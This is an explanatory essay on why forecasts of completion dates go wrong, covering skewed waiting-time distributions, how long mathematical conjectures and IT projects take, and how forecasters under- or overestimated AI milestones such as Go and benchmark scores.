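A duration can't be less than zero but has no upper limit, so most distributions of waits are skewed, with a peak at fairly short durations and a long tail. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the duration follows a bell-shaped normal curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of durations lie between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

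On a normal curve the most likely value (the mode), the middle value (the median) and the average (the mean) coincide. On a lognormal curve they separate. If the median is $m$, they are:

| Forecast | Formula | If $m$ = 20 years and σ = 1 | Chance that the result comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | $m e^{-\sigma^2}$ | 7 years | 84% |
| Median | $m$ | 20 years | 50% |
| Mean | $m e^{\sigma^2/2}$ | 33 years | 31% |

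On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ standard deviations below the median, so the result comes later than the mode with probability Φ(σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 69% for σ = 0.5, 84% for σ = 1 and 98% for σ = 2. Even a forecaster who knows the whole distribution and predicts the most likely date will therefore be too early about five times out of six when σ = 1.

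Simon's chess forecast was too short by a factor of about four. With σ = 1, 35% of results take at least four times as long as the mode, but only 8% take at least four times as long as the median. Simon's error would therefore be ordinary if he had named the most likely date, and fairly unusual if he had named the median.

### Goals with several parts

Software developers' estimates for single tasks may be closer to the median completion time than to the mode. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, analysed a dataset of estimated and actual times he found online. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean was 1.81. He stresses that this is only one dataset and others may differ.

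But even if developers estimate the median of every task correctly, they will tend to finish the project late if they add those medians to get a schedule. Suppose a project has three tasks, each with a median of one week and σ = 1. Bernhardsson calculates that the total has a median of 3.98 weeks and a mean of 4.95, so a three-week schedule will be too short roughly two times in three. This happens because each task can finish at most one week early but many weeks late. Magne Jørgensen of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, also warns that adding medians usually underestimates the total effort, and says that people in software engineering are not very aware of the problem.

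The least predictable task contributes most to the expected total time. If the three tasks keep their one-week medians but have σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the mean total rises to 10.2 weeks, and the last task accounts for 7.4 of them. The Summer Vision Project's plan had a similar mix of tasks, listing the recognition of cups beside jobs that programmers understood much better.

The effect is stronger when a goal needs several results that people pursue at the same time, because the slowest of them sets the date. Suppose that a machine needs five independent abilities, and that each has an even chance of being ready within ten years. The chance that all five will be ready by then is

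$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. For an even chance of having all five, each must have an 87% chance of being ready. If the time for each ability follows a lognormal curve with σ = 1, that takes about 31 years, and on an exponential curve it takes about 29. A forecaster who gave ten years because each part seemed about ten years away would be out by a factor of three, with no optimism about any of the parts. The first section's building project went wrong through many small risks, whereas here every part is as likely as not to be late.

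The abilities might not be independent. If one discovery would provide all five, the median stays at ten years. If the five are instead rival methods for the same result, and any one would do, the chance of success within ten years is 97%. Simon's chess forecast required only one method to succeed, while his forecast that machines would do any work a man can do required every ability that work involves. By this reasoning he should have allowed much more time for human work than for chess, but he allowed only twice as long.

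### The remaining wait after ten fruitless years

When a forecast date passes without a result, how much longer the forecaster should allow depends on the tail of the distribution of solution times.

If researchers have the same known chance of solving a problem every year, the wait for a solution follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. A problem with a median wait of ten years at the start still has a median remaining wait of ten years after ten or fifty years without a solution.

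Under a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, the remaining wait grows. The chance that a problem is still open after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $t_0$ is the shortest possible wait and a smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. To find the median remaining wait after $t$ years, look for the later time $T$ at which this chance has halved:

$$\left(\frac{t_0}{T}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad \text{so} \quad T = 2^{1/\alpha}\,t$$

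The median wait still to come is therefore

$$t\left(2^{1/\alpha} - 1\right)$$

After ten fruitless years, this gives about 4 more years if $\alpha = 2$, 10 more if $\alpha = 1$, and 30 more if $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 1$, the remaining wait always equals the time already spent. Forecasters could therefore have been reasoning correctly even though, as Hofstadter remarked, a computer chess champion still seemed more than ten years away after ten years of work.

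Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines why things that have lasted a long time often have a long time left. He shows that not knowing the yearly chance of an ending is enough to produce this pattern, even if that chance doesn't fall.

For example, suppose (with invented figures) that a forecaster in 1957 thought a problem was equally likely to be easy or hard, and that researchers solve half of the remaining easy problems every five years and half of the remaining hard ones every fifty. The median wait is then 13 years, so the forecast is 1970. If the problem is still open in 1967, it is more likely to be hard, because only 25% of easy problems last ten years, compared with 87% of hard ones. The chance that it is hard has risen from 50% to 78%, and the median remaining wait is now 32 years. The forecast has moved from 1970 to 1999, although the forecaster made no error in either 1957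 or 1967.

Ord proves more generally that if every yearly chance between zero and some maximum seems equally likely at the start, then in the long run the waits follow a power law with $\alpha = 1$, the case in which the remaining wait equals the time elapsed. The remaining wait is still very uncertain. There is a one in four chance that it will be more than three times the time elapsed, as happened with computer chess, which took thirty more years after the first ten.

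The result has limits that matter for AI. The effect eventually fades if the yearly chance of success is known to be above some minimum. It also weakens if that chance grows as researchers learn more. If the chance rises in proportion to time, the exponent becomes 2, and ten fruitless years imply only about four more. If it rises exponentially, the effect disappears. Brute-force chess may have been close to this last case, because computer speed grew exponentially and the method needed little else.

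Elapsed time is also a poor guide when better evidence exists. In 1979, 22 years after Simon's speech, the rule with $\alpha = 1$ would have predicted that a computer would become chess champion in 2001. Counting from Shannon's description of computer chess in 1950 would have given 2008. The trend in chess ratings pointed to 1993, which was about as close to the true date of 1997 as 2001 was, and it didn't depend on choosing a starting year for the research.

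### How long conjectures stay open

In 2010 New Scientist published an estimate by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland based the estimate on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open, and leaving out unsolved problems biased it towards short waits.

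Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with Wikipedia's list of conjectures. They found usable dates for 144, of which 60 were settled and 84 were open. An exponential curve with a 1% chance of solution per year fitted the data adequately, implying an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69.

They could not show that the exponential was right. They also tried a lognormal curve, an inverse Gaussian and a Burr distribution, which has a power-law tail. Curves with exponential-like tails seemed to fit slightly better, but the differences were not significant. The choice makes a huge difference to forecasts, as one can see by calculating the median further wait from three of the fitted curves:

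| Years already open | Exponential | Lognormal (median 67 years, σ = 1.2) | Burr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 | 76 | 215 |
| 100 | 69 | 97 | 388 |
| 200 | 69 | 133 | 721 |

The same data are therefore consistent both with ignoring a century of failure and with expecting almost four more centuries of waiting because of it. The most likely wait on the lognormal curve is 16 years, less than a quarter of the median, but the 16-year figure is especially doubtful because Hisano and Sornette excluded waits under 20 years before fitting the curves.

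The list of conjectures seems to be missing many that took only a few years or decades to prove, probably because people are more likely to remember a conjecture that stayed open for a century than one proved within a year. Very long waits are also hard to measure because the number of mathematicians has grown. The number of new conjectures added each year rose by about 2% annually, roughly in line with world population. At that rate, only about 14% of all conjectures are more than 100 years old, so few have had time to show a very long wait, and the distribution of waiting times could have a heavy tail that doesn't appear in the record.

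Their estimate for P versus NP also shows how easily one can misuse such a curve. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, which matches the chance that mathematicians would solve a problem posed in 1971 within 53 years:

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 53} \approx 0.41$$

But the problem was still open in 2012, and on an exponential curve the years already spent count for nothing. Only twelve years remained, and the chance of a solution in that time was

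$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 12} \approx 0.11$$

or 11%. Allowing for more mathematicians would raise this a little. Nobody solved the problem by 2024, which is unsurprising on either figure.

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits them closely. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that includes open problems without pretending to know when someone will solve them. Suppose that there are ten conjectures and that someone proves one of them after 5 years, so 90% survive. Two others are still open but only 8 years old, so they drop out of the count at that age. If someone proves one of the remaining seven after 20 years, the estimated share still open at that age is

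$$0.9 \times \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.77$$

The result supports Hisano and Sornette only weakly, because both groups took their conjectures from Wikipedia. Bergal also warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, and more likely to call a conjecture notable if it was hard.

The exponential fit is a little surprising. Conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easy ones should be solved first, so the chance of a solution should decline with age. The growing number of mathematicians may raise the chance each year and roughly offset this decline, or the lists may contain few easy conjectures to begin with. If either explanation is right, a nearly constant rate across the whole list doesn't mean that any particular conjecture has a constant and known chance of solution.

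These curves may already be out of date. OpenAI claimed solutions to several long-standing problems between September and October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If such claims hold up, past waits will probably overstate future ones. Some recorded waits were also too long. Scientific American reported that most of the help AI systems had given with the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions was literature search, so a problem could be listed as open because nobody had noticed the solution.

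### Overruns in IT projects

Conjectures have no planned completion dates, so they show how long hard problems take but not how people forecast them. For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 information technology (IT) projects that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of these projects, so they could compare forecasts with outcomes.

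Overruns and underruns were about equally common, and the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, but the mean was 1.8. In the worst case, a project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. The average overrun of 80% was much larger than the 30–40% found in earlier surveys of software. Part of the reason may be that those surveys used small samples, which often miss the rare disasters that dominate an average.

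Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the costs have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential curve. Above twice the estimate, they fit a power law equivalent to a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.3$. (They write the exponent as 2.3 because they describe the height of the curve instead of the share of projects beyond each point.) Under this distribution, a project that has already cost three times its budget has a median final cost of about five times that budget.

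The schedule data covered 962 projects and had a thinner tail, equivalent to $\alpha = 2.3$ for projects that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned. At that value, about 5% of those projects would take at least four times as long as planned. Errors as large as Simon's therefore occur in ordinary IT work but aren't typical.

The evidence for a power law is stronger for costs than for schedules. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) recommends first checking whether a power law is plausible and then comparing it with other curves. Flyvbjerg and colleagues did both for costs, and the power law passed the check and fitted better than the lognormal. For schedules, they describe only a test that failed to reject the power law. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) points out that a lognormal can look like a power law over part of its range. An earlier study of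 106 software projects at one company found that a lognormal described the ratios of actual to planned duration, which averaged about two.

Even for costs, the fitted exponent changes with the point at which the tail is taken to begin. A single power law would have the same exponent for every starting point, so the true curve is probably more complicated. For some starting points, the exponent is low enough to make the theoretical mean infinite, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist. That claim depends on the few most extreme projects. The dispute matters a great deal for insuring projects against ruin, but less for explaining delays by a factor of four, which either curve allows.

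Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns have heavy tails because the parts of a project depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which trouble in one component spread to those that depended on it. Most components had few or no connections, but one directly affected 75 others. The simulated overruns resembled a power law only above about 29 times the budget, while the tail in the real data began at twice the budget. The simulation shows that dependence can produce extreme overruns, but it doesn't show that dependence caused those in the data. Dependence is still a plausible explanation for overruns in early AI programs, such as those for vision, whose parts each needed results from the others.

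Skewed outcomes also complicate arguments about motive. Flyvbjerg attributes many overruns on public works to optimism and lying. *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* (Forster, 2018) reports that two researchers in Australia, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, say no evidence supports delusion and deception as the main explanations for overruns on transport projects. An average overrun can't settle the dispute, because the IT projects had a large average overrun even though their median estimate was accurate.

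### Late results that skew does not explain

A true median forecast is too early half the time, however long the tail of late solutions. Skew can therefore explain why most results are late only if people forecast the most likely date, assume everything will go smoothly, or combine the dates for separate parts incorrectly.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that firms typically presented their estimates as the most likely value. But if those estimates had been the modes of a lognormal curve with σ = 1, 84% of projects would have overrun, and only about half did. Either the firms were giving something like medians or managers cut the work to fit the budget. Jørgensen asks whether people in the software industry know what they mean by an estimate, which could be a best case, a most likely value, a median or a figure with a margin added. A historian can't tell which of these Simon meant by "within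 ten years".

The thesis students in the second section provide a better test, because they gave more than one date. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.53, 70% of results fall after the mode, and the mean is about 1.5 times the mode. The theses came close to both figures, so the students' best estimates could have been accurate modes. Their worst-case dates could not have been accurate, because a date that assumes everything goes badly should lie far out in the tail, and more than half the students missed theirs.

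The students with weekly tasks were also confident that they would meet their predictions, but most of them didn't. Someone who knowingly predicted the most likely date on a skewed curve, by contrast, should have expected to miss it more often than not.

The RAND panels of 1964 gave explicit medians, yet most of the events compared in the previous section came late, and many had not happened even by the 90% date. Skew alone can't explain that. The researchers who bet against David Levy in 1968 implied a median of at most ten years. A program took 21 years to beat him, but one lost bet is weak evidence of bias, because a wait of at least 21 years had a 23% chance if the median was ten years and σ was 1.

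### Selection among unsolved problems

Problems that are still open are a selected sample, so studying only them can make good forecasts look bad. Suppose that forecasters give an accurate median of ten years for each of 100 problems, and that every problem has the same constant chance of being solved each year. After twenty years, researchers will have solved about 75 of them, about 50 within the forecast time, and the remaining 25 will all be overdue. A historian who looked only at the unsolved problems would conclude that the forecasters were always too optimistic. Studying only the solved problems would make the forecasts look too pessimistic, because two-thirds of those problems were solved early.

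Problems also differ in difficulty, so those still open are increasingly the ones that were hardest from the start. Goals such as a general household robot stayed well known because machines kept failing to reach them, while few people remember the RAND automation panel's good forecast for computer searches of legal information. Unless someone chose the forecasts before knowing how they turned out, the share that were late depends as much on which ones people remember as on how well researchers predicted.

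## AI milestones that came earlier than forecast

Since 2015, several AI results have arrived before their predicted dates. Early results would be rare if the planning fallacy governed every kind of forecast, so these cases help test whether there is a general lateness bias, a tendency across many forecasts for results to arrive after the predicted date.

### Forecasts for the game of Go

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the board game Go, told a New York Times reporter that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. A program beat one of the world's best players less than nineteen years later, and the reporter recalled Hut's remark in a 2016 article.

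Hut had good reasons for caution. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why the method that won at chess didn't work for Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, but a Go player can have more than 250, and a game of Go lasts about 350 moves. A chess program can also judge a position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces. In Go, the value of a stone depends on whether its neighbours will survive, perhaps a hundred moves later, and programmers had no simple formula for that.

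From about 2005, Go programmers got round the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times, and rates a position by how often these games end in a win. If 73% of the random games after one move are wins, and 54% after another, the program explores the first move further. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used this method, and by 2014 it had beaten a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

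After a match of this kind in early 2014, a reporter for Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the article at length, gives his answer: "I think maybe ten years." Coulom added that he did not like to make predictions, and the reporter thought ten years might be too optimistic. According to *Computer Go*, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

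People quote Hut and Coulom because their forecasts were so wrong, but other forecasters did better. Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that in August 1997 players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. If the chance of success was the same every year, those odds imply a median date of 2014, which was slightly too early.

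The same year, Darren Cook, a programmer, asked computer Go enthusiasts for their predictions. John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, thought they were too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes how Cook took the bet for $1,000. Tromp beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 but lost 3–1 to a stronger program, Zen19, in January 2012, so Cook was apparently too optimistic by only about a year.

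In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of Deep Blue, also predicted that computers would master Go in about ten years, and he was nearly right. He expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part, but AlphaGo relied on them. In June 2015, forum user phillip1882 asked Go players when programs would reach the top professional rank (*when do you think computers 9 dan?*, 2015). The earliest option was 2020, and only 3 of the 21 voters chose it.

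| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | 2016 or 2017 |
| Tromp | 1997 | No lost match before 2011 | Lost in 2012 |
| Hsu | 2007 | About 10 years | 9 years |
| Coulom | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | 2 years |
| Go forum | 2015 | Median of 2025 | Less than 1 year |

Hut and Coulom both allowed about five times as long as was needed. Their errors were proportionally about as large as that of Simon's chess forecast, which allowed only about a quarter of the time needed.

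Extrapolating from Go programs' past progress would have given a better forecast than Coulom's guess. Zen19 rose from 1-dan to 5-dan on an internet Go server between 2009 and 2012, and each dan rank is worth roughly one stone of head start. In March 2012 it beat a top professional with a four-stone head start. At a gain of one stone a year, programs would have needed no head start by 2016. In 2014 they still needed four stones, which moved the projected date to 2018, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that progress had slowed. Coulom may have given the slowdown too much weight.

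Older disappointments may also have made people cautious. At an event for Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, recalled that around 1980 people liked to guess when a computer would become chess champion, and that nearly everyone else had been far too optimistic. He himself had allowed until 2011. The moderator then polled the audience of computer scientists about Go, and only one person chose less than ten years. Thompson's story can't have encouraged early dates, but the vote is poor evidence of what the audience believed because the question confused some of them.

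AlphaGo added neural networks to the search. One suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, and both learned from games instead of from rules a programmer had written. Schaeffer and colleagues had thought it best to skip such estimates. Forecasters can fail to foresee methods as well as obstacles. Surprises mostly delay a person's own plan, but an unforeseen method can help a whole field reach a milestone earlier than forecast.

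### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Forecasts with stated probabilities are better evidence than remarks to reporters, which are hard to score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI programs would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH uses problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU uses multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test how well programs identify images altered to fool them and recognize actions in short videos. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 in prizes on each question.

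*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the contest's first forecasts with the results. The best program had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their predicted distributions. Programs did somewhat better than expected on the videos and somewhat worse on the altered images.

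The forecasters had not expected MATH scores of about 50% until June 2025. Progress they thought would take almost four years took less than one, or about a quarter of the predicted time.

However, Google published the record-breaking result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, says that Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. When progress comes in one jump, how good a forecast looks can depend on the deadline. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic.

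Hypermind, the platform that ran the contest, also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone had put the MMLU result outside his 90% range. The limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without such limits, and the 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

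AI researchers had probably expected even less. Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025, and at least one person had told the group the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what programs could do. A commenter on his first review pointed to a similar jump on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who had looked up how scores on new benchmarks usually change might have allowed for a jump on MATH.

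Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were unsurprising. He may have learned from the previous year's quick feedback, as weather forecasters do, although this is only two questions and he was grading himself. The Hypermind forecasters learned less. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

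### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity and the technologies connected with them. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

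The AI questions covered MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

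| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because advances in language models drove all of them. A forecaster who underestimated language models would have been wrong about all four, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 chance in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but those figures would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

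The superforecasters also erred partly because they missed recent news. Steinhardt found that their first answers gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They gave those answers at about the time Minerva reached 50%, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

In the same exercise, the forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic. For 2024 the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median expert expected 600,000, but the total was about 10,000. The superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI, so a general habit of optimism can't explain both errors. Carbon removal needs large plants, with sites, suppliers and permits,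 and looks more like the building projects for which Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy, whereas a laboratory can announce a new benchmark score as soon as it has run the test.

### Forecasts for 2025 and later

By the end of 2024, people following AI closely had seen several milestones arrive earlier than forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030.

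| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
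| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters underestimated revenue the most, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to triple at most, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

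In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its standing panel expected the best score that year on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though on an earlier set of problems, so the comparison is rough.

Meanwhile, forecasts of broader abilities have moved later. The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions of when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, meaning a single system that can pass several different tests. The median prediction moved from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. Neither date has arrived, so the earlier forecast could still prove correct.

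*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research by 2027. Its authors later judged that events were moving more slowly than the scenario. Events can easily fall behind a scenario that follows one fairly smooth path, just as building work falls behind its schedule. The scenario's dates also need not match its authors' median forecasts. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's median for human-level AI was at one point around 2031, and when a distribution is skewed toward later dates, the most likely date comes before the median.

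### Judging other people's work

In the tutorial experiment, observers predicted later dates than the people doing the task, and the observers' dates were too late. Most of the forecasters who underestimated AI were observers in this sense. Hut was not building a Go program, and few of the people predicting MATH scores were training the models that would achieve them. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament were also less pessimistic about AI progress than the superforecasters, as we would expect if distance from the work made people cautious.

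Outside observers may forecast milestones too late simply because they know less than insiders. DeepMind's program beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but the company announced the win only on 27 January 2016, when *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) described the program. Anyone who relied on public results to make a Go forecast between those dates was using outdated information. One participant in the forecasting tournament commented on Steinhardt's second review that he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The sample therefore lacked one of the best-informed forecasts.

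Coulom's forecast is harder to explain, because he had written one of the world's best Go programs and was still far too pessimistic. He was not part of the project that succeeded, and if he judged the future by his own program's progress, his estimate made no allowance for a well-funded newcomer. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, far more than Go programmers usually had. Coulom was forecasting the progress of the whole field, so one such group was enough to prove him wrong. To test whether insiders are optimistic about their own work, we would need the date that DeepMind's team privately set for itself in 2014.

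### Computing power and trends

More spending and better chips have rapidly increased the computing power available for AI. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals eventually exceeds any quantity that grows by a fixed amount, so people who expected the same improvement every year would have given dates that were too late. Steinhardt's review attributes the MMLU gains up to June 2023 mainly to larger models trained on more data, which offers some support for this explanation.

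The MATH forecasters, though, did not draw a straight line. They expected scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, with the largest rise at the end. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, which is slow near 0%, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. On such a curve it makes more sense to measure progress by the log-odds of a correct answer,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are right. By this measure the forecasters expected a fairly steady rise of 0.5 to 0.9 from one June to the next. Minerva's result was a rise of 2.6 all at once. They had roughly the right shape of curve and badly underestimated the speed.

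Computing power was only part of the reason. Minerva was a very large language model, but Google also trained it on extra mathematical text, had it solve each problem many times, and submitted its most common answer. It scored 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem, so using the most common answer added the last 17 points. None of these ideas was new in 2022, but the forecasters would have had to guess that somebody would soon combine them at that scale.

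In several other cases people went wrong by ignoring the trend. Epoch AI read the reasons that some forecasters gave for their Cybench answers, and thought they had underestimated the scores partly because they called the test hard without extrapolating from existing results. For Go, extrapolating the trend in handicap stones would have given a better forecast than Coulom's. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters as a whole did no better than a rule that continued the current trend, although many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which made the rule more likely to do well.

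People could have a general tendency to neglect past records when they forecast, even though what they forecast doesn't always come late. If they neglect a record of late projects, they give dates that are too early. The same neglect produces dates that are too late when the record is one of rapidly rising scores and the problem they are considering looks impossibly hard.

### Narrow tests and broad abilities

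People often forecast a late date for a test because they believed passing it required something like human intelligence. In 1997 David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, said that a Go program had to "play smart like a person". *Computers are very good at the game of Go* was written by a programmer who had expected strong Go play to require an understanding of how people think, and who was sorry to learn that random games were enough. Hofstadter had made the same mistake about chess. If a narrow method can pass such a test, machines will pass it earlier than forecast while still lacking the ability it was supposed to measure.

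This explains how some results can come early and others late in the same years. The only disappointing score in Steinhardt's contest was on altered images, which tested whether a program could withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. The Metaculus question requires one system to have several abilities, so its date depends on the slowest to arrive. Harpy, by contrast, had a narrower task in 1976, when a restricted grammar helped it meet its goals for speech.

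Researchers seem to have treated narrow results as weak evidence about broad ones. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences in 2019 and compared their answers with a survey from 2016. The median date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the date for human-level machine intelligence moved only from 2058 to 2060. Only 20% of those contacted replied, and the two surveys defined human-level intelligence slightly differently, but neither seems likely to explain such a large contrast.

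The separation didn't last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecast in the most recent large survey was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. By then a single language model could answer exam questions, write programs and hold a conversation, so it was harder to dismiss each result as a trick.

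The explanation therefore works better for Go than for language models. The Olympiad is a narrow test compared with a job, but contestants have to write proofs for unfamiliar problems in several branches of mathematics. Revenue isn't a test, and customers paid the three companies almost twice as much as forecasters expected, presumably because they found the systems useful for something other than benchmarks.

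### How the choice of cases affects the pattern

Accurate forecasts are less memorable than failures like Hut's. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, David Levy says he once predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997, which was correct. Whether AI seems to arrive early or late depends on whether one collects surprises or failed promises.

The time of scoring can also create a bias. Forecasters answered the Olympiad question with a year, and they could score it in 2025 only because a system had succeeded. If none had, the question would still be open, and the errors of people who had named too early a date would not yet have been counted. As with the solved problems in the previous section, scoring only settled questions makes forecasters look too pessimistic.

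Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that one of its author's January forecasts for the year already looked too conservative by early March. The forecast was for the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time. A count of wrong forecasts in the middle of the year will include too many early arrivals, because a forecast that AI won't do something that year can fail at any time, but a forecast that it will can't fail until the year ends.

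Benchmark questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, and the organisers of Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey chose theirs beforehand. The results described above include twelve such forecasts, not counting the Olympiad. Programs scored clearly higher than expected in eight of them, lower in two and about as expected in two. If early and late results were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The twelve also overlap, since MATH and MMLU each appear twice and all the scores date from a few years in which language models improved quickly. Benchmark forecasts in those years probably did underestimate how fast scores would rise, but the best evidence comes from two tests and one kind of program.

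## Whether collected forecasts point to a general bias or to causes particular to AI

Simon's forecast for chess and Hut's for Go are famous failures, so we can't judge from them how AI forecasters usually perform. Collections of forecasts are a better guide if the collectors didn't choose forecasts because they were wrong. The best-known collection covers forecasts of human-level AI since 1950, but one of the most quoted findings from it was based on a misreading of a spreadsheet.

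### Ninety-five forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of these predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the entry was a survey.

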